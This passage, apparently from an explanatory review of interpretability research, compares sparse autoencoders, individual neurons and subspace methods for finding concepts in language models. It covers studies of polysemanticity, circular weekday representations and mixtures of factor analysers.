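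The parent feature was no longer lost when they gave the smaller dictionaries as many active entries per text as the largest ones. This helps to reconcile their results with Dorrell's. A penalty on strengths always favors replacing two active entries with one, so it always favors splitting. A top-k rule with a large enough $k$ does not, because the second entry does no harm unless it takes a place needed for another concept. Whether nested concepts survive may therefore depend mostly on how an autoencoder enforces sparsity and whether it allows enough active entries. No one knows the right number for a real model, although the simulations in Peng and colleagues' paper suggest that a rough choice can work.

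The tests support the view that sparse dictionaries converge on something stable, but not necessarily on the model's own units, since stable patterns in the texts could produce similar convergence. The largest dictionaries for the two embedding models also shared only about 11,000 of their 131,072 features by the stricter of two criteria. The tests used finished embeddings rather than a language model's residual stream, which Peng and colleagues name as the natural next place to look.

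### How much less mixed the features are

Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, compared how much concepts mix in individual neurons and in individual dictionary features. For each concept in a dataset, they took the 80 neurons or features with the highest average activation, then calculated the share common to all the concepts. For four parts of speech in Google's Gemma 2, the share was about 38% for neurons and about 18% for features from a dictionary of roughly 16,000 entries. Dictionaries of about 65,000 entries had less overlap on all five datasets.

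A neuron that responds to several concepts may still respond to each at a different level. Fereidouni and colleagues therefore also compared each neuron's full activation distributions for different concepts, using a distance that is 0 if all the distributions are identical and 1 if none overlap. The table shows the averages for Gemma 2.

| Dataset | Neurons | 16,000 features | 65,000 features |
|---|---|---|---|
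| Parts of speech | 0.34 | 0.54 | 0.60 |
| News topics | 0.37 | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| Emotions | 0.32 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| Encyclopedia categories | 0.41 | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| Named entities | 0.31 | 0.58 | 0.62 |

The improvement is consistent, but the score measures disentanglement imperfectly. A neuron with a different activation level for each of four news topics would score 1, even though it carries information about all four. A neuron that is high for sport and has the same distribution for each of the other three topics would score only 0.64. A dictionary feature that is active for sport and exactly zero otherwise scores 1 under a special rule. Some of the gap between neurons and features may therefore come from the zeros that a sparse autoencoder produces by design.

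A stronger reason for caution is that good reconstruction and readable features are weak evidence that a dictionary has found the right directions. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov (2026) trained autoencoders with either the feature directions or the activation patterns restricted to random values. These did almost as well as fully trained ones on interpretability ratings (0.87 against 0.90) and on classifying concepts from a few features (0.69 against 0.72), and no worse when used to edit a model's behaviour (0.73 against 0.72). On synthetic data, three of four leading types of autoencoder recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features while accounting for about 71% of the variance.

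### Concepts that are not sparse

Sparsity can make the set of directions unique if concepts are rare, vary separately and don't nearly cancel out. We can only assume that a model's concepts meet these conditions, and some of the most familiar ones are not rare. Every full sentence has a tense, and almost any text has some degree of formality. In a 2025 study that Dorrell discusses, Sun and co-workers found dictionary features in Gemma 2 that were active on 10% to 50% of the data, often in pairs that pointed in opposite directions. Dorrell explains the pairs with a one-dimensional example. When the sparsity penalty is small, a quantity that is at its lowest value more than half the time gets one dictionary entry. Any other quantity gets two opposite entries, one for its high values and one for its low values.

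Such a pair can represent one common concept well enough, but the original problem returns when there are two. If formality and positivity both vary along a bell curve, their points again form a round cloud with no sparse directions. A sparse autoencoder would still return a dictionary for them, but its directions would be arbitrary. The clearest sign of this would be that another training run produced different ones.

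## Neurons or learned directions: whether a new set of axes is needed

Researchers began to learn new directions for concepts because single neurons seemed too mixed to interpret. They call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated things. The best-known example, in the 2014 image model InceptionV1, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In 2023, Anthropic argued for learned features instead in *decomposing language models into understandable components*. Turning a feature up changed the model's behaviour in predictable ways, and different models had largely the same features. In late 2026, several researchers argued that the field had given up on neurons too early.

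*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) lists three observations behind the move away from neurons. Neurons respond to unrelated inputs, a concept's representation seems to change from one layer to the next, and many neurons seem to share the work of recalling a single fact. The first is a failure of isolation, because the neuron mixes concepts, and the third is a failure of containment, because no single neuron holds the whole fact. The recent work answers the isolation objection much better than the containment objection.

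### What a neuron reads and what it writes

The neurons in this dispute are the hidden units of the feedforward layers, not the dimensions of the residual stream. There is good reason to expect their axes to matter, because a feedforward layer applies a function such as ReLU to each hidden unit separately, so the result depends on the choice of axes. For example, ReLU changes (1, −1) to (1, 0). If we first turned the axes clockwise by 45 degrees, the same point would be (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and turning the axes back would give (1, −1). The residual stream mostly adds vectors, which gives the same result whatever the axes.

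In many recent language models, each neuron computes two weighted sums of the activation $x$, passes one of them through a function called SiLU, and multiplies the results:

$$s = \text{SiLU}(\langle g, x \rangle)\,\langle u, x \rangle, \qquad \text{SiLU}(t) = \frac{t}{1 + e^{-t}}$$

The neuron then adds $s\,w$ to the residual stream, where $w$ is a fixed vector. SiLU is a smooth version of ReLU, so the first sum acts as a gate that passes or blocks the second.

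| Gate sum $\langle g, x \rangle$ | Second sum $\langle u, x \rangle$ | Neuron's activation $s$ | Added to the residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 7.9 | 7.9 times $w$ |
| 4 | −2 | −7.9 | −7.9 times $w$ |
| −4 | 2 | −0.14 | Almost nothing |

A neuron therefore has two poles, one for each sign of its activation. The poles add vectors in opposite directions and may respond to quite different texts. The vectors $g$ and $u$ determine what the neuron reads and serve as probe vectors. The neuron writes along $w$, which serves as a representation vector.

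A neuron's meaning can look different depending on whether it is judged by the texts that activate it or by its effect on the model's output. Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open language model from Meta, that is active for the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and for John, the author of the fourth Gospel. These topics are unrelated, so the neuron is polysemantic when judged by its inputs, but in both cases it makes the word "John" more likely. An automated description based on the texts that activate the neuron doesn't mention John. Much of the earlier work relied on such descriptions.

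### Cat faces, car fronts and V shapes

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that superposition was the wrong explanation for the classic examples of polysemantic neurons. Cammarata works at Goodfire, an interpretability company, and co-wrote *Zoom In*, the 2020 paper that presented those examples. According to the superposition account, a network with too few neurons packs unrelated concepts into the same ones almost arbitrarily. The mix of concepts in a neuron would then reveal very little, and researchers would have to separate the concepts before studying the network.

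Cammarata now thinks the neuron for cat faces and car fronts detects V shapes. According to Leiphone's *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, a Chinese news report on the essay, foxes' pointed faces, flames and the jets of water from a fireboat all activate the neuron's positive pole, while balls, wheels and round faces activate its negative pole. Researchers had originally studied such neurons by generating images that activate them as strongly as possible. Because the training images included many cats and dogs, the generated images contained whiskers and fur, which made this neuron look like an animal detector. Cammarata's team constrained the generated images to follow the way real images activate the neuron, and examined both poles.

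The other classic example was a car feature that seemed to spread into a group of dog neurons. *Zoom In* interpreted this as the network storing one concept among others, for later neurons to recover. Cammarata reports that no later neuron uses that combination. The supposed dog neurons respond to objects that face the camera and look symmetrical, whether they are dogs or cars, and their output feeds separate circuits for dogs and cars. He knows of no other published circuit with the structure that the superposition account requires.

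These reinterpretations are plausible, and the fireboat is good evidence for the V shape because we would not have predicted it from either of the original categories. However, they change the neuron's description without changing its responses. The neuron is still highly active for cats, which is a problem for anyone who wants to use it to find all the cars in a set of photographs or to remove the network's information about cars.

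Cammarata's experiments on architecture test more directly whether a shortage of neurons causes the mixing. In the last layer of the original InceptionV1, almost no neurons were easy to interpret. He retrained the network at the same size and on the same data, but with later design improvements that engineers had introduced to help deep layers learn. In the new last layer, 99% to 100% of the neurons were easy to interpret. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also broadly interpretable. The smaller networks had one neuron for many kinds of car, while the larger ones had separate neurons for specific kinds.

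In a harsher test that Leiphone describes, Cammarata reduced one layer from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. All ten neurons remained interpretable but became broader. One neuron for curves and rings replaced ten detectors for curves at different angles. If the superposition account were right, a network with so few neurons in that layer should have packed unrelated concepts together.

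Since the size of the network stayed fixed in the first experiment, a shortage of neurons can't be the main reason the original last layer was hard to interpret. It is less clear how far this applies to text. The last layer of an image classifier feeds directly into a list of labelled categories, which pushes its neurons to line up with things that people have names for. A language model's neurons have no such list. Cammarata also judged for himself which neurons were "easy to interpret", in what he calls an informal essay.

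### How many jobs a language model's neuron has

Earlier audits of language models had gone badly for neurons. Cammarata recalls that in 2023 Anthropic's researchers gave the median neuron of a small model 0 points out of 14 for interpretability, and his own project at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open Chinese model, he now estimates:

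| What the neuron pole responds to | Share of poles |
|---|---|
| One main job, often with small related offshoots | About 90% |
| Two related jobs | About 7% |
| Not yet understood | About 2% to 4% |

Better tools explain some of the change. For example, a neuron for the Titanic seemed to have unrelated roles, but the tool had analyzed only the preceding text, so its results didn't show that the neuron was often active just before the word "boat". Treating a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate poles also helps, because a neuron with one role for each sign then counts as two poles with one role each.

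Cammarata acknowledges that the estimate depends on what counts as one job, since weak activations include looser associations. The Titanic neuron, for example, responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. He explains most remaining cases of apparent polysemanticity by what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron comes to respond during training to things related to what it already detects, and then to things related to those. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Leiphone retells a longer chain from yellow rapeseed flowers to a dog in a field of flowers and eventually to broccoli.

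An explanation of this kind is hard to refute, because almost any two things can be connected through enough links. Watching the neuron develop during training does constrain the explanation, since the links have to appear in the right order. But even if the explanation is right, a neuron that responds to both flowers and broccoli still mixes the two for anyone who wants to read only one.

Several prominent researchers were unimpressed by the essay. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) reports that Chris Potts of Stanford called it little more than a hunch, and that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found it interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the overall picture. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work. Cammarata accepts that how much combinations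 of neurons matter is still an open question.

### Removing neurons and predicting them

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to the essay, tests the idea with measurements that depend less on one person's judgement. It studies Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each feedforward layer in such a model consists of many groups of neurons called experts, and a router picks a few experts for each token.

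They first asked how many neurons matter at once. For each token, they kept the 320 strongest of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts and set the other 92.2% to zero. The loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token, rose by 2.9%. If the loss had started at 2, the model would have given the right token about 94% of its former probability on average. This suggests that a neuron's weak activations contribute little, so a description of the neuron can concentrate on the strong ones. The 320 neurons differ from token to token, so the result doesn't show that 92% of the model could be deleted.

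This agrees with an earlier result on circuits, the groups of components that together produce a particular output. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons give as sparse a set of features as sparse autoencoders do. An explanation that uses neurons therefore need not be longer than one that uses learned features.

Tigges and colleagues then grouped each neuron's activations by cause and effect, and only secondarily by the topic of the text. They traced which earlier neurons had produced many of these activations and which later ones used them, and clustered the results into what they call modes. Most neurons had either a single mode or one that accounted for nearly all of their effect. One neuron for Colorado had a rare second mode for tornadoes. Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that some neurons are polysemantic.

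Finally, AI agents ran experiments on neurons and wrote a short description of each. Three tests measured how good the descriptions were.

- **Detection:** a second model, given only the description, judged whether the neuron would be active in a passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
- **Simulation:** a model predicted the neuron's activation token by token where it was strongly active. Removing the neuron damages the model's predictions, and putting the simulated values in its place repaired 73% of the damage that could be repaired.
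- **Synthesis:** an agent used the description to write text that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The simulation result is the most impressive, because a vague description would give the wrong values. Detection against random text is much easier, because a description like "places in the western United States" would distinguish a Colorado neuron's texts from random ones even though it wrongly includes Utah. An accuracy of 95% is also less useful than it sounds when a neuron is rarely active. If a neuron is active in one passage in a hundred, and the judge is wrong 5% of the time on both kinds of passage, only about 16% of the passages the judge picks out will activate the neuron.

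A description might also fail on unfamiliar text. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks which documents Goodfire used and proposes tests on gibberish, on prompts designed to break a model's safeguards, and on patterns that the model can only have learned from the prompt. Both requests are reasonable, since people often want interpretability for situations that nobody foresaw. Dorrell found that sparse dictionaries departed from their usual pattern on code and French articles, which suggests that the choice of text can matter a good deal.

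### Whether a neuron writes two concepts at once

Shone and Dunlap studied what neurons write. They interpreted each neuron's output vector with the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) introduced to find the concepts that a model is ready to put into words. A Jacobian is a table of how much a small change in each input number changes each output number. The J-lens averages these tables over many token positions to get one linear map per layer. Applied to a neuron's output vector $w$, the J-lens lists words that the vector makes more likely.

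Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. They tested their hypotheses by switching neurons off and by moving neurons' outputs to other layers. An output kept roughly the same meaning in most layers, which answers the objection that representations change between layers.

The 1% includes only neurons that write unrelated concepts "at once". A neuron whose output vector is the sum of the representation vectors for "John" and "tornado" would count, because it adds both whenever it is active. A neuron that is active for two unrelated topics but writes only "John" would not count. Nor would a neuron that writes one concept at its positive pole and an unrelated one at its negative pole, because it never adds both together. The result is therefore evidence that output vectors are fairly pure, but it doesn't show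 how mixed the inputs are. It is compatible with the comparison by Fereidouni and colleagues, in which neurons mixed concepts more than dictionary features did, because that comparison was based on when neurons are active.

The lens produces a list of words, so it may miss a concept that doesn't correspond to any word, such as a sentence's grammatical structure. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, also note that some token positions contribute very noisy values to the average. Their improved version groups activations into clusters, computes a separate map for each, and mostly discards the clusters that give poor readouts.

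### Larger models need more neurons for each token

Tigges and colleagues' figures on sparsity come from a single model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. It set the allowed rise in loss at 2.9%, as in Goodfire's test, and measured how many neurons each model had to keep per token to stay within that limit. Seventeen of the models were dense, meaning that every neuron is available for every token.

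| Dense family | Range of sizes | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

The share of neurons needed fell with size in all four families. In Gemma 3 it fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the total number of neurons grew 36-fold, so the number needed rose about 20-fold. Part of that rise may come from the measure, because larger models start with a lower loss, and 2.9% of a lower loss is a stricter limit.

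Goodfire's model also looks less sparse when all its neurons are counted. Tigges and colleagues left one expert untouched because it is active for every token. With that expert included, their rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons. Ranking all the neurons together is a more efficient way to choose, and when inneratom-ai did this, 12% were enough to keep the loss within the limit.

The router may explain some of the apparent selectivity of neurons in mixture-of-experts models. An expert's neurons seem to respond to very few kinds of token, but only among the tokens that the router sends to that expert. In two such models, inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens with k-means, a standard clustering method, and the neurons looked almost as selective, so the sorting accounted for much of the effect. The test hasn't yet been repeated on Goodfire's model, where the router depends much less on which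 token it receives.

None of these counts contradicts the claim that each neuron has one job, since a larger model could use more neurons to make finer distinctions. But a full account of one prediction by the largest Gemma 3 model would involve about 286,000 neurons, and short descriptions of each would not make a readable explanation. inneratom-ai plans a labelling study to test the claim that 90% of neuron poles have one main job.

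### One job per neuron and one neuron per concept

Even if every neuron had exactly one job, a concept could still be spread over many neurons and mixed with other concepts. Suppose a layer has four neurons, each active for one combination of tense and subject. Each neuron's job fits in a short phrase, but tense is spread over all four neurons and mixed with subject.

| Sentence | Neuron 1: past, law | Neuron 2: past, science | Neuron 3: present, law | Neuron 4: present, science | Neurons 1 + 2 |
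|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past, law | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Past, science | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Present, law | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Present, science | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

If the four kinds of sentence are equally common, neuron 1 alone gives the tense with 75% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. It also gives the subject with 75% accuracy, so it isn't isolated from that concept. If neuron 1 is removed, the tense can still be read exactly from the other three. The sum of neurons 1 and 2 gives the tense exactly and carries no information about the subject. A linear probe trained on tense could find this direction, but a sparse autoencoder's training would not favor it, because the neurons already describe every sentence with a single non-zero number.

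Real neurons seem to behave somewhat like this. Cammarata's larger image models have separate neurons for specific kinds of car, so the general concept of a car is spread over more neurons than in a small model, much as feature splitting spreads it over more dictionary entries. Shone and Dunlap usually had to alter many neurons before a model gave a wrong answer about a fact. Most of those neurons stood for concepts related to the fact, so its representation is readable even though it is spread out.

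The difference also appears when people use neurons to detect or steer. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) chose neurons by the texts that activate them and the words they promote, without training anything. These neurons detected harmful text better than a search for keywords or similar passages, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. When used for steering, however, the neurons' output vectors worked about as well as trained methods. This fits the idea that neurons are purer in what they write than in what they read, although other explanations are possible, such as a trained classifier's ability to combine many neurons that each hold part of the concept.

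Even if each neuron represented a single concept, the residual stream would still mix concepts. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers with 14,336 neurons each, about 459,000 in total, and all of them write into a stream of 4,096 numbers. Their output vectors can't all be orthogonal, and attention adds further vectors to the same stream. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that something like superposition occurs in the residual stream but not in the neurons. One reason is that the stream needs compression much more than the neurons do. Another is that superposition everywhere would create too much interference, and correcting the resulting errors would probably take more resources than superposition saved.

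Reading a concept from the residual stream therefore still requires directions other than its coordinate axes. The neurons' output vectors are good candidates that require no extra training. However, Llama-3.1-8B has about 112 of them for each dimension of the residual stream, and they overlap as the entries of a learned dictionary do.

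## Subspaces: concepts that need more than one dimension

A neuron or a dictionary entry represents a concept with a single direction. One direction is enough for a concept that is either present in a text or absent, or that varies along a single scale, such as how positive the text is. But the days of the week repeat in a cycle, and some language models represent them as points on a circle, which takes two dimensions.

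### When a feature is irreducible

Many concepts with several values don't need their own subspace because they break down into simpler parts. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025) proposed a test for this in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*. They define a feature broadly, as one or more numbers that a model computes for some of its inputs. A feature with several dimensions is reducible if shifting and rotating its axes can split it into parts $a$ and $b$ in either of two ways.

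A feature is irreducible if no choice of axes splits it in either of two ways. In the first, the parts are statistically independent, so that $p(a, b) = p(a)\,p(b)$. Latitude and longitude could be an example, since many texts about places involve both, but knowing one gives little information about the other. In the second, the feature is a mixture of cases that never occur together, at least one of which needs fewer dimensions than the whole feature. For example, if every breed of dog has its own direction, the labrador direction is zero in a text about a poodle.

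To see why a circle of days passes this test, number the days from Monday = 0 to Sunday = 6 and place day $n$ at

$$\left(\cos\tfrac{2\pi n}{7},\; \sin\tfrac{2\pi n}{7}\right)$$

Monday is then at (1, 0), Tuesday at (0.62, 0.78) and Sunday at (0.62, −0.78). The coordinates depend on each other, because if the first is 0.62, the second can only be 0.78 or −0.78. The days are also not a mixture of simpler cases, because no straight line passes through more than two of the seven points.

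Two dimensions also make each day linearly separable from the others. Only Monday has a first coordinate above 0.8, and the same threshold separates any other day when applied along that day's direction. If the days lay on a line, a threshold could separate only the two at the ends.

Real activations are noisier, so Engels and colleagues measure irreducibility as a matter of degree. They found the circles by grouping similar entries in sparse autoencoder dictionaries and rebuilding activations from one group at a time. For the weekday group in GPT-2, the two coordinates shared at least 0.95 bits of information at every rotation of the axes, but 47.5% of the points lay close to a single line. That share falls between the 18% measured for a clearly irreducible feature and the 64% measured for a mixture in tests on synthetic data. On a score combining both measures, the weekday group ranked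 ninth of 1,000.

GPT-2 also had circles for months and for years of the twentieth century. In Mistral 7B, a larger open model, "winter" lay between December and January. But Engels and colleagues looked through about 2,000 groups of Mistral's features and found no other clear cases. They don't know whether such features are rare or their method misses them.

### How models use the circle

A circle is convenient for calendar arithmetic because moving forward by $m$ days is the same rotation from any starting day. If $\theta_n = 2\pi n/7$, the new coordinates are

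$$\cos(\theta_n + \theta_m) = \cos\theta_n\cos\theta_m - \sin\theta_n\sin\theta_m$$
$$\sin(\theta_n + \theta_m) = \sin\theta_n\cos\theta_m + \cos\theta_n\sin\theta_m$$

Saturday is at about 257 degrees and two days is a turn of about 103 degrees. Together they make 360 degrees, which is Monday.

Engels and colleagues gave models prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" and the equivalent for months.

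| Model | Weekdays correct | Months correct |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 of 49 | 143 of 144 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 of 49 | 125 of 144 |
| GPT-2 | 8 of 49 | 10 of 144 |

GPT-2 has the circles but did no better than guessing, so having a circle doesn't mean a model can calculate with it.

Engels and colleagues tested whether the larger models use their circles. They trained a probe to find the circle's plane at the token for the starting day, moved the activation's position in that plane to the point for another day, and set everything outside the plane to its average over all the prompts. In early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation with one from a prompt about the new day. At layer 8 of Mistral, the new answer became about 13 times as likely as the original one on average (a difference of 2.58 in the model's scores). With the plane from the sparse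 autoencoder, the ratio was about 7.

They also tested points inside and outside the circle that don't correspond to any real day. Mistral's answer depended mainly on the point's angle. Phrases such as "very late on Monday" fell between Monday and Tuesday, which suggests that the circle represents continuous time as well as the seven day labels.

The experiment shows that the plane is enough to represent the day, but not that it contains all the information about it. Engels and colleagues averaged out the rest of the activation because copies of that information there might have interfered. We also don't know whether the models use the formulas above, as small networks trained only on modular arithmetic do. In Mistral, the feedforward layers compute the answer at the last token of the prompt. By layer 29, separate codes for the starting day and the number of days explained only 70% of the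 variation there, and adding a circle for the answer raised this to 85%. This is evidence that the answer has a circle too, but it doesn't show how the model gets from the starting day's circle to the answer's.

### The cost of covering a plane with single directions

A sparse autoencoder can describe a circle with two dictionary entries if both can be active at once. If it can use only one entry at a time, it needs many entries, each pointing to a different part of the circle. With $N$ evenly spaced directions and strengths that can be negative, the largest error for a circle of radius $t$ is $t\sin(\pi/2N)$.

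| Largest error allowed | Entries needed, one active at a time | Entries needed, two active at a time |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of the radius | 16 | 2 |
| 1% of the radius | 158 | 2 |

Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, proved a general version. If a concept fills part of a sphere in $q$ dimensions and only $k < q$ entries can be active for it at once, the number of entries needed for an error of at most $\varepsilon$ is

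$$N \geq C\left(\frac{t}{\varepsilon}\right)^{(q-k)/k}$$

where $C$ doesn't depend on $\varepsilon$. For a concept in three dimensions with one active entry, the exponent is 2, so reducing the error tenfold takes about a hundred times as many entries. Once $k$ reaches $q$, just $q$ entries describe the concept exactly.

The theorem requires the concept's values to fill a continuous patch. The seven days alone are separate points, which seven entries would cover perfectly, one for each day. The bound therefore applies to the week only if the model also uses the positions between those points, as the phrases about early and late in the day suggest it does.

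Even with a generous limit on active entries, a penalty on strengths still favours splitting the concept among extra entries. Dalili and Mahdavi prove that this holds even when the existing entries already rebuild the concept exactly, but their proof doesn't cover top-k rules. In their simulations with a top-k rule, cutting the number of active entries from 64 to 32 raised the number of entries that shared most of a 16-dimensional concept from about 32 to 647. For a four-dimensional concept, the number stayed near 8.

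Their alternative makes a group of directions the unit of sparsity. For each group $g$, the encoder computes several weighted sums of the activation at once, $p_g = E_g f$. It keeps the $s$ groups for which $p_g$ is longest and rebuilds the activation as

$$\hat f = \sum_{g \text{ kept}} D_g\, p_g$$

Using more coordinates within a kept group adds no penalty, so splitting a circle into arcs has no advantage. A separate penalty shrinks dimensions that a group hardly uses. It only partly worked on synthetic data, where groups that matched one-dimensional concepts still used about four dimensions.

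The GPT-2 version had 4,096 groups of six directions, with 20 groups active per token. Dalili and Mahdavi compared it with three ordinary sparse autoencoders that had the same total number of directions.

| Measure | Groups of directions | Best ordinary autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction quality kept after rebuilding | 98.7% | 99.7% |
| First-letter features fully absorbed by others | 8.7% | 21.4% |
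| Average absorption for families such as weekdays and colours | 23.9% | 46.4% |
| Accuracy in telling which member of a family is present | 86.2% | 68.9% |
| Score for short descriptions of when a unit is active | 83.2% | 88.4% |

The result for family members is the fairest of these comparisons, because each method could use at most six directions. The absorption score for families favors groups, since it treats each group as one unit but treats ordinary entries separately.

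A group can also hold more than one concept. One group in GPT-2 responds to days, months, years and seasons, each in a different part of its six-dimensional space, so the group as a whole doesn't isolate the days from the months. Groups also don't always contain a whole concept. When Dalili and Mahdavi removed the weekday group's subspace from Mistral's activations, the probability of a weekday name where one was expected fell from 90% to 45%, which suggests that much of the information was still available elsewhere.

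### Neighbour distance minimisation

Huang and Hahn (2025), in *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, divide the whole activation space once into orthogonal subspaces that every activation uses, whereas grouped autoencoders select a few parts for each activation. They think of each subspace as a variable with one value at a time, such as the previous token, which can't be both "the" and another token. Values that exclude each other can share a subspace without interfering, but variables that occur together need separate subspaces.

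The method learns a rotation $R$ of the activations, then cuts the rotated list of numbers into blocks, one per subspace. Let $h_i^{(s)}$ be the part of activation $i$ that falls in block $s$. Training searches a large sample for the activation $i^*$ that is nearest to $i$ within that block and adjusts the rotation to minimise

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_s \sum_{i=1}^N \left\lVert h_i^{(s)} - h_{i^*}^{(s)} \right\rVert$$

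This works because mixing independent variables spreads the points out. Suppose formality and positivity vary independently and evenly between 0 and 1. Along each true axis, a sample of 1,000 points covers a length of 1, and the average distance from a point to its nearest neighbour is about 0.0005. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees spreads the points over a length of 1.41 and raises the average distance by 41%. If both concepts followed the same bell curve, no rotation would change the distances, so the method has the same limit as sparse autoencoders.

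More generally, distances to neighbours indicate entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. The total dependence among the subspaces is

$$\sum_s H(h^{(s)}) - H(h)$$

where $H$ is entropy. A rotation leaves $H(h)$ unchanged, so lowering the entropy within the subspaces makes them less dependent on each other. Huang and Hahn describe this link as heuristic.

The rotation can't determine how large each subspace should be. For GPT-2, Huang and Hahn start with 24 blocks of 32 dimensions and regularly estimate the mutual information between pairs of blocks, which is how much you can learn about one block from the other. They merge pairs whose mutual information is high relative to their size, and stop when no such pairs remain. As a result, the method may merge concepts that usually occur together. For example, Huang and Hahn didn't expect it to separate a city's country from its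 continent.

They tested it on GPT-2 using five pieces of information whose role in the model earlier researchers had traced. One was the starting year in "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", which the model needs to complete the sentence with a later year. They replaced one subspace at a time with its value from a sentence where the starting year was 1701. Replacing one 64-dimensional subspace lowered the probability of a valid answer by about 30 percentage points, while none of the other twelve lowered it by more than about 5.

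They summarised this concentration with the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure inequality. It is 0 if all subspaces have equal effects and close to 1 if one subspace has all the effect.

| How the space was divided | Average Gini coefficient |
|---|---|
| Neighbour distance minimisation | 0.71 |
| Groups of sparse autoencoder features | 0.56 |
| Principal components, two orderings | 0.38 and 0.32 |
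| Original axes or a random rotation | 0.21 |

The score of 0.71 is somewhat inflated, because Huang and Hahn chose the best of 24 settings using the same five tests. But the settings' scores ranged from 0.52 to 0.71, and 22 beat the best alternative, so the advantage doesn't depend on picking the best one.

Most of the 11 subspaces in GPT-2's fifth layer had a meaning that could be described. One held the previous token, another the position in the text and a third the topic. Five held slightly different information about the last few tokens, and two had no clear meaning.

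In two larger models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Gemma-2-2B, the researchers used texts that contradict facts the model has learned, such as a false statement that Max Planck won the Nobel Prize in Literature. The model can then repeat "Literature" from the text or recall "Physics". In Qwen, replacing the activation in one 256-dimensional subspace with its value for an invented person made the model always repeat the text. A different subspace, of 64 dimensions, affected only the model's use of the text. With simpler ways of dividing the space, the two effects tended to occur together. Here too, the researchers reported results from the best settings.

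### Mixtures of factor analysers

Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, drop the assumption that one set of subspaces suits every activation. They divide the activation space into thousands of regions and give each its own small subspace. Their statistical model, a mixture of factor analysers, dates from the 1990s. It assumes that an activation in region $k$ has the form

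$$f = \mu_k + W_k z + \text{noise}$$

where $\mu_k$ is the centre of the region. The columns of $W_k$ are the main directions in which activations vary around that centre, and $z$ holds the activation's position along them.

Training starts from centres that a standard clustering method provides, then adjusts all the regions together to make the observed activations as probable as possible. It maximises the average of

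$$\log \sum_k \pi_k\, \mathcal{N}\!\left(f;\ \mu_k,\ W_k W_k^\top + \Psi\right)$$

Here $\pi_k$ is the share of activations that come from region $k$, $\mathcal{N}$ is the Gaussian (bell-shaped) density, and $\Psi$ is the noise in each coordinate of the activation. Rotating the columns of $W_k$ leaves the density unchanged, so the data determine the subspace but not the axes within it.

Shafran and colleagues trained mixtures with 1,000, 8,000 and 32,000 regions on two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, using 100 million activations per model. Each region had ten dimensions. One region in Llama covers film genres. Moving an activation towards the region's centre makes words such as "thriller" and "comedy" more likely, while moving it along directions within the region favours particular genres or television. A broad concept such as emotion usually spans several neighbouring regions.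 About 61% of the regions they checked shared a theme with at least one of their three nearest neighbours.

To test whether the parts match concepts that a model uses, they trained smaller mixtures on a benchmark's data. The benchmark asks a method to locate a piece of information, such as the country of a city, and then checks whether changing that part of the activation changes the model's answers correctly. The results for Gemma were:

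| Information to locate | Principal components | Sparse autoencoder | Mixture | Subspace learned from labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continent | 70.0% | 71.7% | 85.7% | 84.2% |
| Language | 56.0% | 58.9% | 64.0% | 69.7% |
| Country | 53.0% | 56.1% | 60.0% | 67.7% |
| Position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question | 77.9% | 64.9% | 80.2% | 92.0% |

The results for Llama were similar, except that principal components beat the mixture on multiple-choice questions (74.3% to 70.5%). Shafran and colleagues used labels to select the relevant parts of the mixture, as the benchmark also does for sparse autoencoders, so the mixture is not fully unsupervised here.

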